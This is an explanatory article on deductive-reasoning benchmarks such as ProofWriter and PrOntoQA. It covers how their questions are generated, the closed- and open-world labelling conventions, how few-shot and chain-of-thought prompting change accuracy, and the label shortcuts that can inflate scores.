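# Accuracy on ProofWriter, PrOntoQA and similar logic benchmarks: what it measures and how few-shot prompting changes it

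## Synthetic deduction tests and how models are prompted on them

ProofWriter and PrOntoQA are benchmarks that test deductive reasoning in language models. In each question, the model gets a few facts and rules in English, called the premises, and has to say whether a given statement follows from them. The correct answer, or label, is True or False, and some versions of ProofWriter also include Unknown. Researchers usually report label accuracy, the share of questions the model labels correctly.

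ProofWriter and PrOntoQA date from the early 2020s, and researchers still use them. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026), for example, reports accuracy on 6,000 ProofWriter questions and 4,000 PrOntoQA questions.

### A question solved by hand

Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, introduced PrOntoQA with a question about a cat named Fae. It has eight premises:

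| Premise | Use in the proof |
| --- | --- |
| Each cat is a carnivore. | first step |
| Every carnivore is not herbivorous. | second step |
| Carnivores are mammals. | none |
| All mammals are warm-blooded. | none |
| Mammals are vertebrates. | none |
| Every vertebrate is an animal. | none |
| Animals are multicellular. | none |
| Fae is a cat. | starting point |

The query is "True or false: Fae is not herbivorous." Only the last premise mentions Fae, so the proof has to start there. Fae is a cat and each cat is a carnivore, so Fae is a carnivore. The second premise is awkwardly worded, but it means that no carnivore is herbivorous, so Fae is not herbivorous and the label is True. The proof applies two rules in sequence, so this is a two-hop question.

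The other five premises can lead a solver astray. Someone who went from "Fae is a carnivore" to "Fae is a mammal" and then to "Fae is a vertebrate" would make no logical mistake but would never reach the answer.

PrOntoQA supplies the reasoning along with the label. For Fae, the reasoning begins "Fae is a cat. Cats are carnivores. Fae is a carnivore." and continues this way to the conclusion. Steps like these that a model writes before its answer are called chain-of-thought.

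### Validity, truth and modus ponens

Both hops in the Fae proof use one rule of inference, modus ponens. If everything that is f is also g, and a is f, then a is g. In symbols, where ∀x means "for every x":

from ∀x (f(x) → g(x)) and f(a), conclude g(a).

In the first hop, f is "cat", g is "carnivore" and a is Fae. In the second, f is "carnivore" and g is "not herbivorous". Saparov and He limited PrOntoQA to questions that can be answered by applying modus ponens repeatedly. ProofWriter's rules can have more than one condition, as in "if someone is big and young then they are quiet", so a single hop may need two facts.

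Modus ponens is a valid form of argument. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a valid argument as one whose form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. The premises don't have to be true. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, the premises are that every toaster is made of gold and that anything made of gold can travel through time, and the conclusion is that every toaster can travel through time. The argument is valid even though all three statements are false. A deduction test measures only whether a model can judge validity, so a model given those two premises should answer True to the conclusion about toasters.

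An invalid argument can also have a true conclusion, and this case matters more for reading accuracy scores. For example, one could argue that John Paul II is a pope because all popes reside at the Vatican and he resides there. The premises and conclusion were all true while he was pope, but the argument is invalid. The same form would let us conclude that the Earth is a basketball, because all basketballs are round and the Earth is round. A model can likewise give the right answer without a valid argument, and label accuracy still counts that answer as fully correct.

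### Why programs write the questions

A program works out the answers to these questions, so nobody has to judge them by hand. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) started this line of work in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* with a test set named RuleTaker. Their program generated random facts and rules, applied the rules until they produced no new facts, and drew its questions from the result. The labels are therefore certain, which is hard to guarantee when people write and mark the questions. A program can also set the difficulty. Saparov and He asked for proofs of exactly one, three or five hops and could then see how much performance dropped as hops were added.

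The third advantage is that synthetic tests can prevent a model from relying on what it already knows. A model trained on a large part of the web could answer the Fae question without the premises, because its training data includes the fact that cats eat meat. PrOntoQA can use the same logical structure with invented words, such as "every wumpus is a tumpus" and "Alex is a wumpus", so that the model has no memorized facts to draw on.

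Saparov and He tested InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, on problems set in invented worlds, the real world and false worlds (where a premise might state that all mammals are cats). It did much better on real-world problems than on the other two kinds, and its accuracy on them did not drop between three hops and five. Saparov and He attribute this to the model using background knowledge to skip hops. To avoid this, *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) states its problems in the logic programming language Prolog instead of English.

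### From trained models to prompted models

A typical RuleTaker question is: "Bob is big. Big people are rough. All rough people are green. Is Bob green?" Clark and colleagues further trained RoBERTa, an existing language model, on about 70,000 such questions. It reached about 99% accuracy on new questions generated by the same program, where guessing would give 50%. A version trained only on questions of up to three hops still got 97.6% of the five-hop questions right.

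In the same paper, a version trained only on questions whose answers the premises either state outright or leave out scored 11.2% at five hops, far below chance. It had learned to answer False to anything the premises did not state, but most of the deep questions were provably true. Clark and colleagues also deleted, one at a time, sentences that a proof depended on. The fully trained model should then have changed its answer from True to False every time, but it did so in 81% of cases. They rightly claimed only that the model reliably reproduced the inputs and outputs of a formal reasoner, and left open whether it was "reasoning" at all.

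ProofWriter, from Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*, reused the RuleTaker questions and added two things. One was a model that writes a proof along with its answer. After training on the data, it gave the correct label on 99.2% of questions and a fully correct proof on 96.2%. On five-hop questions the labels held at 99.3% while the proofs fell to 86.4%, so even here the label was the easier half of the task. (The scoring was strict: a proof with one wrong step counted as zero.)

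The other addition was the label Unknown. RuleTaker follows the closed-world assumption, under which any statement the premises don't prove is false. If no premise bears on swimming, the statement that Fae can swim is labeled False. One version of ProofWriter instead adopts the open-world assumption, under which the same statement is labeled Unknown. Because the same premises and statement can have different labels in the two versions, a model must apply the right convention to answer correctly.

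All these models had trained on tens of thousands of questions from the benchmark itself. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) argued in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that training on a narrow set of examples can lead a model to exploit accidental patterns in them, and RuleTaker's 11.2% is a fair illustration. They instead tested their own model, GPT-3, by including a handful of solved examples in its input, with no further training.

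PrOntoQA belongs to this second period. Saparov and He gave GPT-3 and InstructGPT eight solved questions followed by an unsolved one. They built the dataset to inspect the models' reasoning, so its sentences are simple enough for software to translate back into logic and check each step. InstructGPT's individual steps were mostly valid, but when several valid steps were available, it often chose one that did not lead toward the answer, as in the detour from carnivore to mammal.

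That finding is about a model from 2022, when five hops was a long proof. By October 2026, tests used much longer proofs. For example, *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* uses PrOntoQA questions of up to 64 hops, which the original generator cannot produce.

### What goes into a prompt

The text that a model receives is its prompt. A solved example in the prompt is a demonstration, and the number of demonstrations is the shot count. Brown and colleagues distinguish few-shot prompting, with several demonstrations (typically 10 to 100 in their experiments), from one-shot prompting, with one demonstration, and zero-shot prompting, with only an instruction. None of these methods changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so the model keeps nothing from the demonstrations when it receives the next prompt.

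Here is a two-shot prompt in the style of PrOntoQA:

```
Premises: Every wumpus is a tumpus. Each tumpus is loud.
Zumpuses are not loud. Alex is a wumpus.
Query: True or false: Alex is loud.
Reasoning: Alex is a wumpus. Every wumpus is a tumpus.
Alex is a tumpus. Each tumpus is loud. Alex is loud.
Label: True

Premises: Jompuses are rompuses. Every rompus is not sour.
Each dumpus is sour. Polly is a jompus.
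Query: True or false: Polly is sour.
Reasoning: Polly is a jompus. Jompuses are rompuses.
Polly is a rompus. Every rompus is not sour. Polly is not sour.
Label: False

Premises: Each numpus is a yumpus. Yumpuses are cold.
Every impus is not cold. Max is a numpus.
Query: True or false: Max is not cold.
Reasoning:
```

The model continues from the last word of the prompt. If it follows the pattern, it will write that Max is a numpus, therefore a yumpus, therefore cold, and finish with the label False. Besides the logic, the demonstrations show which labels exist, where the label goes, and that the reasoning should quote each rule before using it. They also solve two-hop problems, the same kind as the test question. Demonstrations from the same distribution of problems as the test question are matched demonstrations, and Saparov and He used eight of them.

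If both demonstrations leave out the reasoning and the prompt ends on "Label:", the model will give a direct answer, a label with no written steps. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) compared prompts with and without reasoning in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, mostly using eight hand-written demonstrations. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, writing out the steps more than doubled the accuracy of the largest models they tried. Small models gained nothing; they wrote fluent but illogical steps. When the demonstrations put the reasoning after the answer, accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning, which suggests that the model was using the steps it had already written.

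*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, 2022) showed that models can be prompted to reason step by step without demonstrations. Adding just the phrase "Let's think step by step" gave large gains over plain zero-shot prompting.

Developers then trained models, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long reasoning before they answer. These are called reasoning models. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced an early one, o1, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a training method in detail. The model writes a batch of attempts at each problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. The reward for the initial version, R1-Zero, depended on the final answer and the layout of the response, not on whether each step was valid. During training, its responses grew much longer and its accuracy on a US maths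 competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Few-shot prompting can hurt reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. The DeepSeek-R1 paper reports that it "consistently degrades its performance" and recommends simply describing the problem and the output format. Current work on logic benchmarks often takes this approach. *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace* (2026) uses no demonstrations for either PrOntoQA or ProofWriter. Its prompts instruct the model to reason step by step and to put "Truth value:" and one of the permitted labels on the last line. For ProofWriter, they also limit the reasoning to 25 steps and require a best judgement if the model has not finished by then. This is a sensible way to avoid blank answers, but some of the correct labels may be guesses.

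The most striking evidence that choices like these can change a score comes from tasks other than deduction. Wei and colleagues cite an earlier result in which reordering the demonstrations took GPT-3 from 54.3% to 93.4% on a test of whether film reviews are positive. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small general-purpose model, one demonstration on GSM8K. It scored 3.0% when a program searched the response for an answer in the dataset's own notation, and 86.9% when a follow-up prompt asked the model for its final number. With sixteen demonstrations, the first figure rose to 81.1%. Most of that rise must come from the model picking up the notation, since the second figure shows that it could already solve most of the problems. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) similarly concludes that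 demonstrations mainly align the output format when strong models solve maths problems. Evidence from deduction tests is needed to show whether this holds for deduction, where a demonstration can also display a method of proof.

Guessing also makes accuracy harder to interpret. If a model solves a share s of True/False questions and guesses at random on the rest, its accuracy is s + (1 − s)/2, so it would score 90% by solving 80% of them. A model that has found a pattern in the wording can do better than random guessing without any logic. In the Fae question as printed, the word "herbivorous" occurs in only one premise, right after "not", and a model could match that phrase to the query without reasoning about cats. What, then, does a 90% score on ProofWriter or PrOntoQA measure, and how much of it comes from the prompt?

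## Choosing a test set: how the questions are generated

ProofWriter and PrOntoQA are each a family of test sets. The sets within a family differ in their labels, proof lengths and even what counts as false, so two papers can both report accuracy on ProofWriter but have tested different things.

### From a random theory to a ProofWriter question

ProofWriter reuses RuleTaker's generator. The program generates a theory, which is a small set of facts and rules, in logical notation and then translates it into English. Clark and colleagues had it draw 1 to 16 facts and 1 to 9 rules at random. Half of the questions are about people and their attributes ("Dave is white"), with four names and seven attributes per theory. The other half are about animals, which can also have relations to each other ("The cat chases the dog"). Half of the questions in each group come from theories that use the word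 "not".

In logical notation, a rule looks like this:

condition ∧ condition ∧ … → conclusion

The earlier example, "if someone is big and young then they are quiet", becomes big(x) ∧ young(x) → quiet(x), where ∧ means "and" and x can be anyone in the theory. Under the semantics of Datalog, a simple logic programming language, a statement is true if the theory contains it or if it is the conclusion of a rule whose conditions are all true.

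After deriving everything that follows from a theory, the program generates the questions. For each depth from zero to a maximum d, it uses one statement with a proof of that depth unchanged as a True question, and negates a statement of the same depth to make a False one. It then adds an equal number of questions about statements it could not prove, negating half of them. Each theory therefore yields up to 4(d + 1) questions, or 24 when d is 5, and half of the labels are True. Simple templates such as "All … people are …" turn everything into English.

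Tafjord and colleagues released their questions in five sets named D0, D1, D2, D3 and D5, with about 100,000 questions each. The number in each name is the largest proof depth in the set, so D0 contains only questions that a model can answer by looking up a fact, and D3 contains questions of zero to three hops. The test portion of D5 has about 2,000 questions at each depth from zero to five, plus another 8,000 about statements that have no proof, so only one question in ten needs five hops.

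Many questions also share a theory. The closed-world D5 has 100,030 questions but only 4,935 theories, or about 20 questions per theory, so a model that misreads one rule can get several questions wrong.

Depth is meaningful in ProofWriter because a five-hop question takes about five hops to prove. A question's depth is that of its shallowest proof. Tafjord and colleagues found that some D5 questions have more than 3,000 possible proofs, but *Certify What You Plant* (2026), an audit of logic datasets, found that 93% of the smallest proof consists of steps that every proof must take. By comparison, a depth-5 problem in FLD×2, another dataset in the audit, has only about two such steps.

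### One theory under two conventions

The theory below is adapted from an example by Tafjord and colleagues.

```
Facts:   Anne is blue.   Anne is big.   Bob is young.   Dave is white.

Rule 1:  Blue people are kind.
Rule 2:  If someone is kind then they are young.
Rule 3:  If someone is young and not kind then they are big.
Rule 4:  All big, young people are quiet.
```

Here are the labels of five statements under the closed-world and open-world assumptions:

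| Statement | Closed-world label | Open-world label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anne is quiet. | True | True |
| Anne is not quiet. | False | False |
| Dave is kind. | False | Unknown |
| Dave is not kind. | True | Unknown |
| Bob is quiet. | True | Unknown |

Anne is blue, therefore kind, therefore young, and since she is also big, she is quiet. Her case is easy because this proof works under either convention.

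Nothing in the theory determines whether Dave is kind, as with the earlier question of whether Fae can swim. In the open-world version, "Dave is kind" would be False only if the theory contained "Dave is not kind" or a rule that led to it.

The convention can also matter in the middle of a proof, as it does for Bob. No rule makes him kind, so under the closed-world assumption he counts as not kind. Logicians call this negation as failure: a statement that cannot be proved is treated as false. Because Bob counts as not kind, he meets the condition of rule 3, which makes him big, and rule 4 then makes him quiet. Under the open-world assumption, rule 3 applies to Bob only if something proves that he is not kind. Nothing does, so the proof cannot start.

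*Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace* uses separate prompts for the two versions of ProofWriter. The closed-world prompt allows the labels True and False, and the open-world prompt adds Uncertain. Both specify "classical deductive reasoning", but the closed-world prompt doesn't state that unprovable statements count as false. In classical logic, the theory above neither proves nor refutes "Dave is kind", so a model that followed the instruction literally would have no correct label to give. It has to infer the convention from having only two options.

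### Three repairs to the RuleTaker data

Some of the original RuleTaker theories broke the rules of Datalog. Tafjord and colleagues describe three faults, all of them in theories that use "not":

- Some theories contained negated facts, such as "Bob is not red", or rules with negated conclusions. These are redundant in a closed world, where Bob already counts as not red unless something proves that he is, and Datalog does not allow them.
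- Some rules had a free variable in a negated condition, as in "If someone is not blue then Bob is happy." To apply this rule, a solver has to know who "someone" could be, and no other condition narrows it down. If we added an unrelated fact about a new person who isn't blue, Bob would become happy.
- A few theories had more than one valid truth assignment, because of a bug in the program that was supposed to reject them. Suppose that Bob is big, that anyone big and not red is green, and that anyone big and not green is red. Bob could be green and not red, or red and not green. Both assignments satisfy the rules, so "Bob is green" has no definite label.

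Requiring theories to be stratified rules out the last fault. A theory is stratified if its statements can be sorted into layers so that a "not" always refers to a lower layer, whose truth values are already settled. In the example, red depends on "not green" and green depends on "not red", so no such sorting exists.

Tafjord and colleagues generated new theories with the same mix of facts and rules to make a repaired closed-world version, CWA. They also made an open-world version, OWA, which keeps negated facts and conclusions because they affect the answers in that setting. They kept the unrepaired data as a third version, "orig", for comparison with an earlier system. The 99.2% label accuracy described above is from "orig".

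"ProofWriter" can refer to any of three versions, each with five depth sets, and the choice affects what a score means regardless of the prompt. With balanced labels, guessing gives 50% on the closed-world version and 33% on the open-world version. A closed-world score also can't show whether a model distinguishes a refuted statement from an unsupported one, because both have the same label.

ProofWriter's labels seem reliable. *Certify What You Plant* translated the dataset's logical forms into its own logic and re-derived the labels of all 11,376 True/False questions.

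### The four steps of the PrOntoQA generator

PrOntoQA questions are more regular. One of Saparov and He's examples, about a creature named Polly, shows how the generator works.

1. The program generates an ontology, which is a hierarchy of concepts. It has between 3 and 10 concepts in a single line without branches. In Polly's case the line is impus → zumpus → numpus → tumpus → yumpus → vumpus → jompus → rompus → wumpus, so every impus is a zumpus, every zumpus is a numpus and so on. A concept can also have a property. For example, tumpuses are large and yumpuses are angry.
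2. The program generates a proof. It picks a starting concept at random, here impus, and makes Polly an instance of it. It then walks up the line, one hop at a time, until it has the required number of hops. The last hop can lead to a concept or to a property. Polly's proof has five hops: she is a zumpus, a numpus, a tumpus, a yumpus and therefore angry.
3. A small grammar turns each link and each property into an English premise, with some variation between forms like "Every zumpus is a numpus" and "Numpuses are tumpuses." The program also adds a distractor, a premise that makes guessing harder. Polly's question ends up with 18 premises, of which the proof needs six.
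4. The program turns the proof into a query, a chain-of-thought and a label. A coin flip decides whether the query is the conclusion ("Polly is angry", True) or its negation ("Polly is not angry", False).

Because the line has no branches and every rule has a single condition, each question has exactly one proof, which uses only modus ponens. Software can easily locate the step where a model goes wrong by comparing its reasoning with that proof. The structure also keeps the questions simple, because at each concept a solver has at most two rules to choose between, one that leads up the line and one that gives a property. *LAMBADA* (2022) notes that PrOntoQA has less varied language than ProofWriter and no conjunctions, so a model never has to find two separate facts that together satisfy a rule.

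Saparov and He varied the number of hops (one, three or five), the kind of ontology (invented, true or false) and the order of the premises. The premises run either bottom-up, in the same order as the proof, or top-down, in the reverse order (Polly's are top-down). For true ontologies, the program draws on three hierarchies that Saparov and He wrote by hand, and for false ones it arranges real words at random. The three settings make 18 combinations, and Saparov and He generated 400 questions for each combination they tested. A single figure for "PrOntoQA" is therefore as ambiguous as one for "ProofWriter" unless the paper states the settings.

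*Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* reports that this generator cannot produce the 64-hop questions mentioned earlier because it has only 17 concept names.

### Rules beyond modus ponens

A lot of ordinary deduction needs more than modus ponens. If the culprit is either the cook or the gardener, and both of them have a key, then the culprit has a key, but a chain of steps like "every wumpus is a tumpus" can't prove this. *Testing the General Deductive Reasoning Capacity of Large Language Models* (Saparov, Pang and colleagues, 2023) extended the generator to cover this and other forms of argument. The result is called PrOntoQA-OOD, for "out-of-demonstration", because it was meant to test models on proofs unlike the ones in the prompt.

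The extended generator uses six rules of inference. In the table, ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not", and A ⊢ C means that C can be proved from A.

| Rule | Form | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Modus ponens | from f(a) and ∀x (f(x) → g(x)), conclude g(a) | Rex is a wumpus. Every wumpus is loud. So Rex is loud. |
| Conjunction introduction | from A and B, conclude A ∧ B | Rex is loud. Rex is sour. So Rex is loud and sour. |
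| Conjunction elimination | from A ∧ B, conclude A | Rex is loud and sour. So Rex is loud. |
| Disjunction introduction | from A, conclude A ∨ B | Rex is loud. So Rex is loud or cold. |
| Proof by cases | from A ∨ B, A ⊢ C and B ⊢ C, conclude C | Rex is a wumpus or a tumpus. Every wumpus is loud. Every tumpus is loud. So Rex is loud. |
| Proof by contradiction | from A ⊢ B and ¬B, conclude ¬A | Rex is not loud. Every wumpus is loud. If Rex were a wumpus, he would be loud. So Rex is not a wumpus. |

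The last two rules require the solver to assume something that may be false and work out what follows from it. Neither ProofWriter's rules nor the original PrOntoQA requires this. Saparov and colleagues left out one standard rule, which proves "if A then B" by assuming A and deriving B, because they saw no natural way to make such questions gradually harder.

Saparov and colleagues also distinguished a proof's depth from its width. Depth is the length of the longest chain of steps, as before, and width is the number of premises that a single step uses. A rule like "everything that is loud, sour and cold is a wumpus" needs three facts about Rex, so a proof with that rule has width three. For the conjunction rules, the generator can increase width by adding conditions to a rule, and depth by feeding the rule's conclusion into another rule. For modus ponens, the width stays at one. For proof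 by cases and proof by contradiction, they fixed the depth at one, because nested suppositions become hard even for people to follow.

The generator can also mix rules within a proof. It picks a rule at random, picks the premises the rule needs, and then generates a smaller proof of each premise in the same way. For example, a proof that Rex is a mammal and not mean could use modus ponens to show that Rex is a mammal, proof by contradiction to show that Rex is not mean, and conjunction introduction to join the two. The user sets a minimum depth and the number of different rules.

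PrOntoQA-OOD has no labels. Each question ends with "Prove:" and a statement that follows from the premises, and the model has to write out the proof. Saparov and colleagues dropped the True/False format because it adds a hidden negation step whenever the answer is False. A PrOntoQA-OOD score is therefore always a proof accuracy and isn't comparable with the label accuracies that most papers report for PrOntoQA.

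### Which set suits which question

| Test set | Labels | Reasoning required | Depth | Proofs per provable question | Form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProofWriter CWA | True, False | rules with one or more conditions, negation as failure | 0–5 | one or more, sometimes thousands | fixed file |
| ProofWriter OWA | True, False, Unknown | rules with one or more conditions, explicit negation | 0–5 | one or more, sometimes thousands | fixed file |
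| PrOntoQA | True, False | modus ponens | 1, 3 or 5 | exactly one | generator |
| PrOntoQA-OOD | none; the model writes a proof | six rules, alone or combined | adjustable | can be more than one | generator |

Researchers need the open-world version of ProofWriter to test whether a model can tell "false" from "not established". Running the same model on the closed-world version as well shows whether it can switch conventions. ProofWriter is also the better choice for testing whether a model can combine several facts in one step.

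PrOntoQA is better for measuring how accuracy changes with proof length, because every question in a batch has the same number of hops and only one proof. Comparing results on its true and false ontologies also shows how much a model relies on background knowledge, which ProofWriter doesn't control for. PrOntoQA-OOD is the only one of these sets that tests proof by cases or by contradiction.

A fixed file lets everyone test on the same questions, but the ProofWriter questions have been public for years and recent models may have been trained on them. A generator can produce new questions for every experiment, which avoids this problem but makes it harder to compare results across papers.

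### The subsets that papers reuse

Few papers that prompt language models use the full sets. Many follow the choices in *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023), which used a language model to translate each question into a formal program and then ran a logic solver on it. Pan and colleagues wanted the hardest part of each benchmark, so they used 500 five-hop questions with invented concepts from PrOntoQA. For ProofWriter, they sampled 600 open-world questions from D5, with equal numbers of each label.

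These samples became a convention. *Non-Interactive Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2025) tests on 600 ProofWriter and 500 PrOntoQA questions chosen the same way. *Prove What You Can* (2026) uses 200 questions from the PrOntoQA sample that Pan and colleagues released, half True and half False.

Most of the 600 ProofWriter questions probably don't need five hops of reasoning, although Nguyen and colleagues describe them as having that depth. Pan and colleagues, who sampled the questions from D5, describe D5 as requiring up to five hops and mention no filter on depth. About 200 of the 600 questions must have the answer Unknown, and those have no proof. If the other 400 are spread evenly over the six depths, as in the full test set, only about 67 questions need five hops. A model could then get all of these wrong and still score 89%.

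*Prove What You Can* samples ProofWriter more carefully, with 45 questions at each depth from one to five and 75 for each label. Depth still can't mean the same thing for every question, because the 75 Unknown questions have no proof to measure. Their depths may follow a RuleTaker convention, which gives an unprovable statement the depth at which the search for a proof fails.

Other papers have changed a benchmark's labels but kept its name. *LAMBADA* reports two sets of ProofWriter results, one for all three labels and one for only the provable and refutable statements. It also uses a version of PrOntoQA with an Unknown label, which the original lacks. Its PrOntoQA scores therefore have a different chance level from those of Pan and colleagues, though both papers use invented concepts and proofs of up to five hops.

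The standard PrOntoQA sample leaves out most of what the generator can vary. It has a single proof length, so it can't show whether accuracy drops as proofs get longer. It has only invented concepts, so it can't show whether a model would do worse when the premises contradict what it knows. The ProofWriter sample leaves out the closed-world convention altogether. And both samples use template English. (ParaRules and Birds-Electricity, two companion sets with more natural wording, come up in a later section.)

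The PrOntoQA sample has also become too easy. In 2023, Pan and colleagues reported that GPT-4, with two demonstrations and chain-of-thought, got 98.8% on PrOntoQA but only 68.1% on ProofWriter. Ni, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-and-Prune*, reached 100% on PrOntoQA and 99.7% on ProofWriter with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A solver does the deduction in their system, so these scores mainly measure how well the model translates English into a program. But the paper also lists GPT-4o with ordinary chain-of-thought at 99% on PrOntoQA, against 72.7% on ProofWriter. *Prove What You Can* uses PrOntoQA only to check that the extra stages of its method do no harm.

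Even the older baselines vary between papers. Ni and colleagues report a score of 91.0% for GPT-4 with chain-of-thought on PrOntoQA, almost eight points below the figure from Pan and colleagues, although the two papers give the same ProofWriter score to two decimal places. A new method that scored 95% on PrOntoQA would beat the first baseline but not the second.

*Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* avoids several of these problems. It treats the two ProofWriter conventions as separate benchmarks, with 3,000 questions each at depths from zero to five, and it generates its PrOntoQA questions at eight depths. However, like the original PrOntoQA questions, these don't test proof by cases or by contradiction.

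## Ways to guess the label without reasoning, and how to block them

A shortcut is a feature of a question that lets a model predict the label without valid inference. A program that writes thousands of questions leaves such features in them. A model that relies on a shortcut gets credit for reasoning it didn't do, and its accuracy can drop to chance when the feature disappears. Shortcuts in logic benchmarks can come from the wording of a question, the mix of labels, statistics such as the number of rules, or what the model learned in training.

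### A phrase that occurs only once

The phrase match that works on the Fae question would work on any PrOntoQA question without a distractor. Each property in the hierarchy belongs to a single concept, so it appears in only one premise, and a model only has to check that premise for "not". Saparov and He found that InstructGPT predicted the labels of these questions almost perfectly.

Their remedy is the distractor mentioned in the previous section. The program makes up a concept outside the hierarchy and gives it the opposite property. If the premises include "Every mammal is a vertebrate", it might add "Every insect is not a vertebrate" at a random position. In Polly's question, the relevant lines are:

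```
Query:              True or false: Polly is angry.
Rule in the proof:  Each yumpus is angry.
Distractor:         Dumpuses are not angry.
```

Without the distractor, "angry" occurs once, and matching it to the query gives True. The distractor adds one occurrence of "not angry", so a model that only matches phrases has to guess between the two.

However, this leaves a weaker cue. The distractor's concept is outside the hierarchy, so no other premise mentions dumpuses, whereas two other premises mention yumpuses. A solver could ignore the rule about dumpuses and answer from the rule about yumpuses, still without tracing what Polly is. A sample question in *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (McGinness and Baumgartner, 2025) has the same cue. It asks whether Alex is luminous, and its premises say that snakes are luminous and dogs are not, but no other premise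 mentions dogs. A model would probably have to train on many PrOntoQA questions to learn this cue. The generator could block it by giving the distractor a hierarchy of its own.

Older evidence from a related task suggests that prompted models rely on wording. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, 2024) asked models whether one sentence follows from another. In some pairs, the second sentence reuses the words of the first but doesn't follow from it. For example, "The actor was encouraged by the lawyer" does not imply "The actor encouraged the lawyer." GPT-3.5-Turbo got 83.8% of these pairs right with no demonstrations but only 38.7% with three. On similar pairs where the second sentence does follow, it improved from 69.5% to 93.3%. The demonstrations seem to have made it more willing to say "follows" without making it better at telling the two cases apart.

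GPT-4 was at least 99% accurate on the misleading pairs with either prompt, but another cue affected it. When Yuan and colleagues added an irrelevant true statement such as "and green is not red" to the second sentence, GPT-4's zero-shot accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. With chain-of-thought demonstrations, it scored 67.3% on the altered sentences.

### Unknown answers that thin out with depth

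If one label is very common, a model can score well by always giving it. In the open-world version of ProofWriter, the share of questions labeled Unknown varies with question depth.

The depth of an unprovable statement is the depth of the deepest failed search for a proof. In the earlier theory about Anne, Bob and Dave, a search for "Dave is blue" ends immediately, because the theory contains no such fact and no rule for concluding that anyone is blue. A search for "Dave is kind" can go back one rule, from kind to blue, before it fails. Long failed searches are rare, so most Unknown questions have a low depth. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* reports that always answering Unknown would score 66% at depth 0 and 4% at depth 5.

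This can make a model look worse at long proofs than it is. Let u be the share of Unknown questions at some depth and s the share of the other questions that the model solves. If it answers Unknown whenever it can't find a proof, its accuracy is u + (1 − u)s. The table applies this to three imaginary models, taking u as 66% at depth 0 and 4% at depth 5:

| Imaginary model | Depth 0 | Depth 5 | Any depth, balanced labels |
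| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| always answers Unknown | 66% | 4% | 33% |
| solves half of the True/False questions, otherwise answers Unknown | 83% | 52% | 67% |
| solves all True/False questions, never answers Unknown | 34% | 96% | 67% |

The model in the middle row is equally good at both depths, but its accuracy falls by 31 points. The model in the bottom row seems to get much better as proofs get longer.

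Real models overuse this answer. *JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on a deduction benchmark with the labels True, False and Uncertain. GPT-4o-mini answered Uncertain to 67.7% of the questions, although only 34.9% had that label. GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, gave that answer to 43.0%. On unbalanced ProofWriter questions, overusing it would cause at least part of a decline in accuracy with depth.

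Drawing equal numbers of True, False and Unknown questions at each depth, as *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* does, ensures that any constant answer scores 33.3% at every depth. Balancing only the sample as a whole isn't enough. The popular 600-question sample from Pan and colleagues has equal numbers of each label, but its Unknown questions probably still come mostly from low depths, which would distort a curve of its results by depth.

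The closed-world version is split almost evenly between True and False at every depth, but the wording of a query can still give away its label. The generator makes False questions by negating provable statements, so "not" in a query about a provable statement means the answer is False. In queries about unprovable statements it means True, and the two patterns cancel out in the full set.

If a researcher keeps only the five-hop questions that have a proof, to make the test harder, a model could label nearly all of them by checking whether the query contains "not". Even the ordinary depth-5 questions would have much of this problem if unprovable statements become rarer as depth increases. The new PrOntoQA questions in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* are balanced both by label and by whether the query is negated.

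### The number of rules as a clue

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, found shortcuts in problems with almost no variation in wording. Each problem in their dataset, SimpleLogic, has facts such as "Alice is happy", rules with one to three conditions, and a query about another adjective. The label is True if the query is provable and False otherwise. A problem has 5 to 30 adjectives, at most four times as many rules as adjectives, and a depth of zero to six.

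They tested BERT, a language model from 2018. They first set its weights by hand so that the first layer reads the text and each later layer applies the rules once. This hand-built model solved every SimpleLogic problem, so if a trained BERT failed, the cause would not be a lack of capacity.

They then generated training and test problems in two ways:

- Rule-Priority sampling picks random facts and rules, then works out which adjectives are provable.
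- Label-Priority sampling first marks each adjective True or False at random, then picks facts and rules that agree with those marks. If "kind" is True and "rude" is False, for example, it can't include the rule "if kind, then rude".

Either method can produce any SimpleLogic problem, but they produce them with different probabilities. Zhang and colleagues generated 560,000 problems with each method, 80,000 per depth, and trained one BERT model on each set. Accuracy on the test problems was as follows:

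| Training problems | Test problems | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
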